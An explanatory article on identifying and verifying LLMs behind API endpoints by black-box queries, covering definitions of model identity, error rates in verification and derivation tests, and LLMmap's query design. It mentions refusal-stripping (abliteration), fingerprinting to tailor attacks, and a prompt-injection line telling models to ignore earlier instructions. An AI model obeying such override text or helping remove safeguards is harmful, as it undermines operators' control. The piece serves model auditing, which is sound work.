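# Identifying and verifying large language models by black-box queries, and how the tests go wrong

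## What is a black-box fingerprint, and what counts as the same model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, but most people who use one never have a copy of it. They send a prompt over the internet to an endpoint, an address where a company serves a model under a stated name, and receive text in reply. The name is the company's claim, and the model actually served may be the expected one, a compressed copy of it, a newer version or another developer's model. One reply is rarely enough to tell which. Black-box fingerprinting is the attempt to identify the model from its replies alone.

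A black-box fingerprint is any measurable regularity that sets one model's output apart from the output of others. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) gave 94 models 96 requests such as "Name a smell" and asked for one-word answers. Most models converge on common answers such as "lavender", but a model that answers "petrichor" tends to give that answer again. These repeated departures from the consensus add up, and forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of the 94 in 92.5% of trials. Whether two endpoints with matching fingerprints serve "the same model" depends on what the person asking means by the phrase.

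### Why one question gets many answers

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token i at temperature T as

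P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature is a setting, chosen by whoever runs the model or sends the request. Suppose only three tokens have any real chance, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leading token rises to 87%, and near zero it wins practically every draw. The exception is an exact tie for first place. In that case the draw stays an even split however low the temperature goes, and a minute change to the model is enough to tip it, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, show.

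Some of the randomness is unintended. Servers process many users' requests together, and both the make-up of the batch and the hardware that handles a request slightly alter the arithmetic. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the returned probabilities fluctuated around an average. These variations can also change the text. Parikh cites a 2025 test in which Alibaba's Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

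A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", that the operator places before the user's message. The user never sees it, but the model continues from both together. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) call the combination of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software the "prompting configuration", and treat it as unknown to the outsider. Even a short system prompt can lower the accuracy of identification. Parikh built profiles of models without a system prompt and then tested 14 of the models with one. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points with a generic line about a helpful assistant, and by 9 to 16 with a made-up persona called Ava. Real configurations can be far longer. The same one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Most of the extra tokens were the same stored text on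 every call, and Parikh could not see what it contained or whether the developer or the intermediary had added it.

So a single answer is weak evidence, and a fingerprint has to be based on the distribution of many answers. There is decent evidence that some model-specific pattern persists despite the randomness of sampling. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gave four small models from the Llama and Qwen lines a system prompt for a software task and collected 50 responses from each across ten combinations of sampling settings. It then measured the probability each model assigned to each response. In general, each model assigned the highest probability to text it had produced.

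### Levels of access, and marks found or planted

An investigator's access to a model determines what they can measure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes its levels of access from software security testing. Black-box access means choosing inputs and examining outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities used to sample each token. White-box access covers the weights (the billions of numbers that training sets), the internal activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Fingerprinting papers often use the term "strict black-box" to make clear that their methods use only the returned text.

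The grey level is attractive because each token comes with several exact numbers, but it is often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) on request, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. A method that needs them can't be used on the rest. A developer looking for copies has white-box access to its own model but may have only black-box access to the suspect. Li and colleagues use "white-box" differently, for a service whose operator discloses the model's name, whether or not the weights are visible.

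A fingerprint is something an investigator finds in a model, whereas a watermark is something a developer puts there. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe fingerprinting as two functions. "Extract" takes a source model and returns a compact description of its distinctive features. "Verify" takes that description and a suspect model, and returns 1 if the suspect shows similar features and 0 if it does not. Watermarking needs an earlier step, in which the owner modifies the source model, for example by training it to give a secret reply to a secret question. That step takes computation, may make the model slightly worse, and is too late for a model already on the internet. Some papers also call a planted signal a fingerprint, but Shao and colleagues reclassify those as watermarks.

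An owner can design a watermark to be improbable in any other model, but nobody designs a fingerprint, so its uniqueness has to be tested. A closely related model may well share it.

### Four meanings of "the same model"

Suppose a developer publishes a chat model with 8 billion weights, which we'll call the original. A hosting company makes a quantized copy by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A law firm makes a fine-tuned copy by training the original further on contracts. An anonymous user posts a copy with refusals removed, having edited the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, a procedure known as abliteration. The developer has also trained a larger sibling from scratch, with 70 billion weights and much the same data and methods. An endpoint could serve any of these five models under the original's name. Such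 variants are not unusual. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses 237 configurations of 25 open models in its tests, including 4-bit and 8-bit copies of four models and refusal-free copies of five.

In the narrowest sense, two models are the same only if they are the same instance, with identical weights, system prompt, sampling settings and numerical precision. The original model at temperature 0.6 is then a different instance from the same model at temperature 1.

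The next sense of "same model" is the same checkpoint, meaning one fixed set of trained weights under any configuration. Quantization is hard to classify here. It involves no new training, so a quantized copy can naturally be called the original checkpoint at a lower precision. But the stored numbers differ, and Richardeau et al. and Shao et al. both count quantization as a change to the weights. A test can use either convention if it states which one.

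A broader sense of "same model" is the same line of descent. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and they call a base model together with its derivatives a lineage. The original and its three altered copies form one lineage, even though neither the fine-tuned copy nor the copy with refusals removed was built from the other. The larger sibling is outside the lineage because its training began from fresh weights, but it would be included if the developer had made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one. A model trained only on another model's replies is also outside the lineage under this definition, however similar the two sound, because it inherits no weights.

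The loosest meaning of "the same model" is the same family, which includes models with shared ancestry and also a developer's whole training line, as in "the Llama models". All five belong to the same family in this sense.

| Pair | Same instance | Same checkpoint | Same line of descent | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, and the original with a new system prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
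| Original and quantized copy | No | Yes, if precision is treated as a setting | Yes | Yes |
| Original and fine-tuned copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original and copy with refusals removed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy and copy with refusals removed | No | No | Yes, through the original | Yes |
| Original and larger sibling | No | No | No | Yes |

The quantized copy has the same relationship to the two retrained or edited copies as the original does. The larger sibling is related to the others only because it belongs to the same model family.

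### Who needs which meaning

An evaluator needs the same instance. If a laboratory measures how often the original gives dangerous advice at temperature 0.6 with no system prompt, the result may not hold under other settings. Richardeau and colleagues cite one study in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 shifted benchmark scores by as much as 10%, and others in which a system prompt made a model safer or changed the opinions in its answers.

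A customer who pays for a named model mostly cares about the checkpoint, and after that about precision. Parikh audited providers of 13 open models, whose prices for the same model differed by up to a factor of thirty. Some providers declared 16-bit precision, some declared 8-bit or 4-bit, and some declared nothing. A buyer who paid for full precision can complain about receiving a quantized copy, unlike one who knowingly chose the cheap 4-bit offer. Settings can also make it hard to tell which checkpoint a customer received. One endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2. But when Parikh switched off reasoning on other providers' K2.5 endpoints, the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The customer may have been getting the right checkpoint in an unexpected configuration, and the one-word answers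 could not distinguish that from a substituted model.

Owners and regulators can want opposite results from the same comparison. An owner looking for copies cares about descent. The fine-tuned copy and the copy with refusals removed should both match the original, because a thief would make such changes. Shao and colleagues mention that fingerprinting exposed a Stanford student group's plagiarism of a model called MiniCPM. But a regulator who has approved the original's behaviour needs the test to distinguish the original from the copy with refusals removed. Richardeau and colleagues ran LLMmap on such copies and found that it generally identified them as the original. LLMmap is designed to do this, but the result doesn't help someone checking whether the safeguards are still there.

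The law has its own notion of "the same model", which fits none of the four meanings neatly. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of that model. If the original's developer quantized it, fine-tuned it or stripped out its refusals, it would still be the same model for the purposes of the European Union's AI Act. The larger sibling is a different model because it had its own pre-training run. When an outsider makes the change, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the outsider takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. Removing refusals takes far less than that. Legal identity therefore depends on who made a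 change and how much compute it took, neither of which can be measured from a model's replies.

Finally, a security tester wants to identify the checkpoint, and the configuration only gets in the way. Attacks on LLMs often work best when the attacker tailors them to one version. If the tester finds that an application runs an open model, they can download a copy, refine an attack on it with white-box access, and then try the attack on the real target. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this two-stage procedure.

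### Why not ask the model its name?

An LLM can give the wrong answer when asked what model it is. Asking is the equivalent of what security testers call "banner grabbing", which means connecting to a server and reading the software name and version it sends back. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues tried questions such as "what model are you?" and listed fourteen models that gave a wrong identity. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, SOLAR-10.7B answered GPT-3, Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker, and one of Google's Gemma models called itself variously Jasper and GPT-3. Those models are now old, but the causes of their errors still apply. Training may not instil a model's name, or may instil the wrong one if the training text was written by other models. An operator can also override the name with one line in the system prompt.

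Even a truthful answer usually gives only the model's family. Only one model in the 2024 tests gave its exact version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports much better results for four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. In the running example, all five models could well give the same honest answer, which would not help the evaluator, the customer or the owner.

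Some models still gave wrong names for themselves in 2026. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey of 190 models in eight languages, used short questions with no system prompt and avoided providers that appeared to inject one. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, and the pooled rate was about 8%. The errors clustered. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 erred only on Chinese prompts. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong name 77% of the time. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), which used indirect questions, found rates of wrong self-identification from near zero to 82% across 16 models, with sharp falls between successive versions of Kimi and Qwen.

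Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, is a common explanation for the Kimi pattern. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when a tester supplied the opening words of an answer by the later Kimi K3, the model completed them with dated version labels for Claude that real Claude models never give for themselves. Distillation probably does not explain every case of a model giving the wrong name, since Claude has also answered that it is Qwen or DeepSeek. Even if distillation does explain Kimi's answers, the wrong name is evidence about its training data and does not show that Kimi contains Claude's weights.

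A self-report can still support other evidence. Parikh found an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose one-word answers matched Google's Gemma 4 and whose input-token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. When asked for its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three samples, while two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time. Another endpoint, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, named DeepSeek in its replies, but its visible reasoning contained a line about being trained by Google. Parikh left that case unresolved.

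Asking a model about its identity can help identify it even when the answer is false. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly said Phi, so the wrong answer distinguished closely related models. Pasquini and colleagues found that, among questions of this type, "Who created you?" got the most consistent answers across different system prompts, and they treated the replies as another behavior to record.

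## What is a false positive in each kind of test?

A false positive is a wrong positive result, so its meaning depends on which result counts as positive. In some papers on black-box fingerprinting, the positive result is "this is the claimed model". In others, it is "this is not the claimed model" or "this model descends from that one". A 1% false-positive rate can therefore mean that 1% of other models were mistaken for the claimed one in one paper, and that 1% of tests on the claimed model wrongly rejected it in another.

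### One comparison or many

In biometrics, verification and identification are different tasks. In verification, or one-to-one matching, someone claims an identity and the system accepts or rejects the claim. For example, a phone compares the thumb on its sensor with its owner's stored print. In identification, or one-to-many matching, nobody has claimed an identity, so the system has to find a name. Police do this when they compare a crime-scene print with every print on file.

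Each extra model fingerprint on file adds another chance of a coincidental match. Forensic statisticians face the same problem with DNA. Suppose a partial DNA profile would match one unrelated person in a million. If the police already have a suspect and the profile matches, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. If they have no suspect and search a database of a million people, they should expect about one coincidental match even when the culprit is not in it. The one-in-a-million figure also applies only to unrelated people, and a culprit's brother is far more likely to match. Similarly, language models derived from the same parent model are more likely to match each other than unrelated models are.

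Closed-set identification is the simplest one-to-many rule. Pasquini and colleagues define it as a classifier that maps a set of replies to one of n known versions, with no option to answer "none of these". Its only possible error is a false match, which is both a false positive for the model named and a false negative for the model that replied. If the model that replied is not among the n known versions, a false match is certain.

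Open-set identification adds the option of answering "none of these". Richardeau and colleagues' decision rule returns either an enrolled instance or the label "Unseen". It makes a false match if it gives an enrolled model the wrong name or gives an unseen model any name. It misses a match if it answers "Unseen" for a model that is in the database. When Richardeau and colleagues report how well they detect unseen instances, "Unseen" is the positive result, so a false positive there is an enrolled instance labelled "Unseen". Pasquini and colleagues use "open-set" more loosely, for a system that returns the nearest stored signature and can take new entries without retraining. Because there is always a nearest signature, such a system needs a separate rejection rule to answer "none of these".

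### Checking one claim

Same-model verification starts from a claim, such as "this endpoint serves model X". *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asks models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, in four languages and records how often each answer comes up. The verifier does this first with a trusted deployment of X and then with the endpoint, and computes a distance s between the two sets of answer frequencies, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Under the simplest rule, the verifier accepts the claim if s ≤ τ, a threshold chosen from earlier trials, and otherwise rejects it. By the biometric convention, acceptance is the positive result, so a false positive is a false acceptance, in which a substitute passes as X, and a false negative is the rejection of an endpoint that does serve X.

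An equality test treats the same claim as a statistical hypothesis. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) write P for the reference model's distribution of replies to a set of prompts and Q for the endpoint's. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the data give strong evidence against it, is P = Q, and the alternative is P ≠ Q. The test compares a sample of replies from each distribution and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. One way to compute it is to shuffle the two samples together many times. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level α, fixed in advance. If the test's assumptions hold, the false-alarm rate is at most α.

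*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test. The questions cover obscure numerical facts that the reference model answers consistently, whether correctly or not, and the test counts how often an endpoint's answers differ from the reference's. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's mismatch rate is no higher than p₀, a cautious upper estimate of how often the reference disagrees with its own earlier answers. If p₀ is 10% and the endpoint returns 100 usable answers, then at a true mismatch rate of 10% the chance of 15 or more mismatches is 7.3%, and the chance of 16 or more is 4.0%. At the 5% level, an endpoint therefore passes with 15 mismatches and fails with 16.

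Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. If a substitute gives mismatching answers 20% of the time, it will reach the threshold of 16 mismatches in about 87% of audits, so the test's power against it is about 87%. A test has a single significance level, but its power depends on the substitute and would be much lower against one with a 12% mismatch rate.

The null hypothesis can also be composite, meaning that it covers several legitimate ways of serving a model. Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and treated a provider as honest if it served the weights at either full precision or 16-bit precision. They ran one test against each version and flagged an endpoint only if both tests rejected. Whichever version an honest provider serves, the test against that version rejects with probability at most α, so the chance that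 both reject is also at most α. The combined test loses some power because a substitute has to look different from two references instead of one.

Passing an equality test does not prove that an endpoint serves the expected model. Fang and colleagues' procedure returns "SAME" whenever it finds too few discrepancies to reject equality, which can happen because the models are the same or because the auditor asked too few questions. An auditor could therefore make every provider pass by collecting very little data.

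### Testing for descent

A derivation test starts from the opposite assumption, that the suspect model does not descend from the source. As in the line-of-descent sense of "the same model", similarity is not enough. Krishna and Jain count separately trained models as unrelated, however alike they are. A positive result is a finding that the suspect descends from the source, and it is a false positive if the suspect was trained independently. A false negative occurs when the test misses a real derivative.

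*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this into a statistical test by adding control models, which resemble the candidate parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test sends all the models the same random prompts and records only the first token of each reply. Let μ be the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with its candidate parent, and μᵢ the share on which it agrees with control i. The null hypothesis for each control is μ ≤ μᵢ. The test declares descent only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

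Those null hypotheses are about similarity, but the conclusion is about descent. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models that different teams trained on similar data. One may well agree with the other more than with any general-purpose control. Rejecting the null hypotheses would then be statistically correct, but the finding of descent would be wrong. The 5% level limits only the errors that come from sampling too few prompts. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't derive a limit for errors like the one in their example and can only measure them by experiment.

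Other derivation tests set a threshold on a similarity score. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) score models known to be unrelated to the source and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They declare that a suspect descends from the source if its score is at least μ + zσ, where z is a number they choose. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) counts how often a suspect gives the unusual answers that the owner has recorded for a private set of prompts. The owner declares descent if the share of matching answers reaches a threshold fixed beforehand.

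| Test | Rule or null hypothesis | Positive result | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Name the best match on a fixed list | A particular name | False match: the wrong name | The right name goes unused (the same event) |
| Open-set identification | Name an enrolled model or answer "unseen" | A particular name | False match: the wrong name, or any name for an unseen model | "Unseen" for an enrolled model |
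| Threshold verification | Accept the claim if the distance is at most τ | Claim accepted | False acceptance: a substitute passes | An honest endpoint fails |
| Equality test | Null: both sources have the same output distribution | Difference found | False alarm: an honest endpoint fails | A substitute passes |
| Derivation test | Null: the suspect is no closer to the source than unrelated models are | Descent found | False derivation finding: an independent model counts as a derivative | A derivative escapes |

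A false positive harms a different party in each of the last three rows. In an equality test, it harms a provider that served exactly what it sold, which is why Fang and colleagues make the false-positive rate their main safety measure. In threshold verification, it harms the customer, who gets a substitute and a certificate that nothing is wrong. In a derivation test, it harms a developer who did their own training and is accused of copying. Shao and colleagues write of "wrongful accusations", and Nikolić and colleagues mention lawsuits and the cost of retraining a model that was never a problem.

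Bruckner's false-rejection rate should be compared with Fang and colleagues' false-positive rate, because both measure how often honest endpoints fail the test.

The null hypothesis also determines which party a test favors when there is too little data. An equality test tends to clear the provider, and a derivation test tends to clear the suspect developer. Threshold verification has no such default, and too little data can cause errors in either direction, depending on τ.

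### One substitution, five tests

Suppose a provider advertises a developer's 70-billion-weight model and serves its 8-billion-weight sibling, which the developer trained separately.

A closed-set system with both models on its list should name the smaller one. Naming the larger model instead is the damaging error, because it makes the provider look honest. If the list includes the larger model but not the smaller one, the system cannot answer correctly and is likely to name the larger model.

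An open-set system can also answer "unseen". If nobody has enrolled the smaller model, that answer is correct and is enough to contradict the provider. If the smaller model is in the database, "unseen" is a mistake, but it does the customer no harm because it still rules out the advertised model. The harmful error is again a false match with the larger sibling.

A false alarm is impossible here because the provider is not honest. The possible error is a false acceptance in threshold verification and a false negative in an equality test. Gao and colleagues provide an old measurement of the equality test's power to distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the power was 75% at the 5% level, so the test would have missed this substitution about one time in four.

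A derivation test with the larger model as the candidate parent should find no descent. If it does, that is a false derivation finding, and a careless auditor might read it as support for the provider because the endpoint "matches" the advertised model. If the developer had instead made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one, the finding would be correct, but the customer would still have received the wrong model. The choice of controls matters because including a sibling of the candidate parent raises the level of agreement that a suspect has to exceed. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, suggest Llama 3.2 3B as one control when the candidate parent is Llama 3.2 1B.

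Every harmful error in this case favours the provider. To measure how often the same tests wrongly flag honest providers and independent developers, an auditor has to run the tests on them and count the false positives.

### A small error rate in a large search

A 1% chance of a false match would be quite good for checking one claim, but it can make a database search wrong most of the time. Bruckner's survey covered 165 models, which is a realistic size for a database. If a system compares an unseen model with all 165, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁵, or about 81%.

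To keep the whole search to a 1% chance of a false match, each comparison would need an error rate of about 0.006%, or one in 16,500. The Bonferroni correction gives this figure by dividing the tolerable overall error rate by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues used the same correction when they tested an endpoint with three sets of prompts. They ran each test at a third of the 1% level and flagged the endpoint if it failed any of them.

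The 165 comparisons are not realistically independent, because they all use the same replies from the target and many of the enrolled models are related. False matches will tend to occur together, so more searches than the calculation suggests will have none, and the others may have several. The 1% is also an average, so a target with a close sibling in the database might have a large chance of matching that sibling and a tiny chance of matching most of the other entries.

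Searching for a model's parent raises the same issue. Nikolić and colleagues note that each additional candidate tested makes a false finding more likely. They instead pick the model most similar to the suspect, stop if it is a control, and otherwise test whether it is significantly closer to the suspect than all the others are. They use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and applies the strictest limit to the smallest. With ten comparisons and an overall level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.5%, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

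Repeating a test over time also increases the number of comparisons. An auditor who tests one honest endpoint every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

### How many flags are right

The significance level is the chance that an honest endpoint fails the test. The chance that a failing endpoint is honest also depends on the base rate, which is how common substitution is among the endpoints tested. Confusing the two chances is known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy.

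If 10 of 100 endpoints serve a substitute model, a test with 75% power detects 7.5 of them on average. At a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags an average of 4.5 of the 90 honest endpoints. False positives therefore make up 37.5% of the 12 expected flags, even though the test flags only 5% of honest endpoints.

About 13% of the flags would be right if one endpoint in 100 were serving a substitute, and about 93% if 46 were. The figure of 46 comes from an unusual market, the "shadow APIs" examined in *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). These are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Of 24 endpoints from three such services, 11 (45.83%) failed fingerprint verification. That rate includes any mistakes the test made, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend it to the other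 14 services they identified. Still, an auditor has much more reason to trust a flag on a reseller of this kind than the same flag on a cloud provider with a long record of honest service.

Richardeau and colleagues' results show the effect of a low base rate in an open-set search. About 9.6% of their test samples came from unseen instances. Their system flagged 41% of those, but only 23% of all its flags were correct. Per 1,000 samples, that is roughly 39 correct flags and 130 incorrect ones, even though the system wrongly flagged only about 15% of the samples from enrolled instances.

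Retesting helps if the errors are random. A second, independent audit of the 12 flagged endpoints would again flag about 5.6 of the substitutes and 0.2 of the honest ones, so about 96% of the endpoints flagged twice would be substitutes. But if an honest endpoint failed because of a legitimate difference in its software, it will probably fail again, and the second result will make the auditor more confident without adding evidence.

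### What equal error rate and AUC leave out

A test needs a very low false-positive rate when the search is large or the base rate is low. The two summary figures that papers quote most often give little information about a test's performance at such low rates.

A strict threshold τ in Bruckner's system rejects nearly all substitutes but also fails many honest endpoints, and a loose one does the reverse. At some threshold the two error rates are equal, and this shared rate is called the equal error rate. Bruckner measured it at 7.3% over 165 genuine trials, which compared two halves of one model's answers, and 27,060 impostor trials, which compared halves from two different models. At that threshold, about 12 genuine trials fail and nearly 2,000 impostor trials pass. A search over all 165 models at the same threshold would produce about 12 false matches for every unseen model.

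An operator can choose a different threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine claims accepted against the share of impostors accepted at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine trial looks more genuine than a randomly chosen impostor trial, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Bruckner's AUC is 0.971. It drops to 0.880 when the reference answers come from a different provider of the same model, which is closer to what a real auditor would face.

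AUC gives equal weight to every false-acceptance rate from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 1% is a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. The equal error rate describes a single point on the curve, which usually lies well outside that range.

Two tests can both have an equal error rate of 7.3% and an AUC of 0.971 but perform very differently at low false-acceptance rates. One could accept 92.7% of honest endpoints without accepting a single substitute, which would make it excellent for searching a large database. The other could accept no honest endpoints until the auditor tolerates a false-acceptance rate of about 2.5%, which would make it useless for such a search. Bruckner's real curve presumably lies between these extremes, but the two figures don't determine where.

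A more direct measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Another is partial AUC, the area under the left-hand end of the curve, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) computes for false-positive rates from 0 to 5%. Both can rank methods differently from the full AUC. In *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which tests whether particular texts were in a model's training data, one older method had an AUC close to that of guessing but sometimes had the highest true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper treats the poor AUC as a reason to distrust the method, but someone who acts only on the strongest results might reasonably care more about the true-positive rate.

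### What zero observed errors can show

Low error rates are also hard to measure. Suppose a test produces no false positives on 100 independent negatives, meaning cases where the correct result is negative. If its true false-positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anything lower. In general, this upper limit is about 3/n for n negatives without an error, which statisticians call the rule of three.

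Fang and colleagues had no false alarms in 16 trials that compared a reference model with itself, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. They also had none in the 30 trials of a second experiment, which would lower that limit to about 10% if the trials were independent. But those trials tested five models under six configurations each, and a model that is stable under one configuration is likely to be stable under another. A search over 165 models needs an error rate of 0.006%, and supporting that rate would take about 50,000 independent comparisons without an error. Bruckner's 27,060 impostor trials are not independent, because they are all pairings of the same 165 models.

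The false-positive rate of a derivation test is hard to bound when many of the negatives share a base model. Hu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as a source model against 693 fine-tuned or quantized negatives and found false-positive rates close to zero. With 693 independent models, even zero false positives would put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at about 0.4%. These 693 are all variants of five base models. If the variants of one base tend to respond alike to the fingerprint prompts, which is what makes fingerprinting derivatives possible, the sample is closer to five independent negatives. With zero false positives in five, the rate could still be as high as 45%. The right limit is somewhere between 0.4% and 45%, depending on how much the variants differ from one another. None of the five bases came from OpenAI, so the experiment did not include a sibling of GPT-OSS-20B,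 the kind of model most likely to produce a false derivation finding.

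## How does a database search name an unknown model?

A database search sends a model a set of questions, turns the answers into numbers and finds the enrolled model with the most similar numbers. The best-known tool is LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It is named after Nmap, a program that identifies a remote computer's operating system by sending it unusual network packets and looking up the replies in a public database. Several papers from 2026 use LLMmap as a baseline. Its training covered only models from 2024 and earlier.

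### Choosing eight questions

A useful question gets different answers from different models, and much the same answer from one model however an operator has configured it. Pasquini and colleagues write the first property as a search for the query q* that puts the most distance between models:

q\* = argmax_q E_(v,v′) [ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q) ) ]

Here v and v′ are two model versions, d measures how different two answers are, and E is the average over pairs of versions. The second property involves one version v under two prompting configurations, s and s′, and the distance should be as small as possible:

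q\* = argmin_q E_(s,s′) [ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

It is easy to write a query whose answers differ between models, or one whose answers stay the same across runs of one model, without getting both properties. Li and colleagues give "write a romantic poem" as a request that produces different text from different models, but also different text each time the same model is asked. Each model's answer to "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921?" is stable, but nearly every model gives the same one.

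Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate questions, some written by hand and some by ChatGPT. A request for bomb-making instructions works well because each model phrases its refusal differently, and a system prompt rarely changes the phrasing. Models often make up answers to questions about the size of their training data, but the made-up answers differ from model to model. A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish shows which language a model replies in. The system prompt can easily change the answers to some questions about a model's identity, such as "what's your name?". To make answers to identity questions more consistent, the researchers added a prompt injection, which is text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and accuracy rose by 4% in their example.

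The two formulas describe what to look for, but Pasquini and colleagues made the final selection with a greedy search that used a more direct measure, the accuracy of the whole system. For each of the 50 candidates, they trained an identification network on the answers to that question alone and tested it on a held-out fifth of the training data. They kept the best question, tried adding each of the remaining 49 to it, kept the best pair, and continued until they had eight. That takes 372 training runs, while trying every set of eight would take about 537 million. The search can miss the best set, and they don't claim that theirs is optimal. But it can pick a weak question that covers cases the others miss, which simply taking the eight best individual questions would leave out.

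The eight chosen queries include the bomb request, the trilingual greeting and two questions about the model's identity. The other four ask about the size of the training data, its cutoff date, climate change, and whether 9/11 was real.

### From answers to a signature

LLMmap first passes each question and each answer through an embedding model, a network that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does this because the wording of answers changes from run to run, so they can't be compared word for word. Each list has 1,024 numbers, and a further layer compresses the 2,048 numbers for a question and its answer to 384. LLMmap includes the question to help it handle paraphrased versions of that question.

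The eight compressed lists then go into a small attention network, which uses information from each answer when processing the others. A ninth list, whose starting values the network learns in training, combines information from the other eight. The 384 numbers it holds after processing are the model's signature. The order of the questions doesn't affect the signature. The network has about 8 million trainable parameters, so it can run on an ordinary computer.

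There are two ways to use the signature. The closed-set version adds a last layer with one output for each of 42 known models and learns to pick the right one. The database version omits this layer and uses contrastive training, in which the network receives two sets of eight answers. Training pulls their signatures together if both sets came from the same model under different configurations, and pushes them apart if they came from different models. The network therefore learns which differences between answers indicate different models, without learning a fixed list of names.

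To identify an unknown model with signature u, LLMmap computes its cosine similarity to every stored signature x:

cos(u, x) = (u · x) / (‖u‖ ‖x‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LLMmap returns the name of the model with the highest result.

Adding a model to the database requires no retraining. Someone who knows which model they are querying sends it the eight questions, preferably under several system prompts and sampling settings. The existing network turns each set of answers into a signature, and the average signature goes into the database with the model's name. Users could in principle build a shared collection this way, as they have for Nmap.

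LLMmap's database can be extended, but its search always returns a name, even when the unknown model isn't in the database. If the three most similar signatures score 0.41, 0.38 and 0.35, none is close, but LLMmap still returns the name attached to 0.41. Adding more models makes it more likely that the right name is available, but open-set identification also requires a separate detector for models that aren't in the database.

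### What LLMmap's accuracy figures measure

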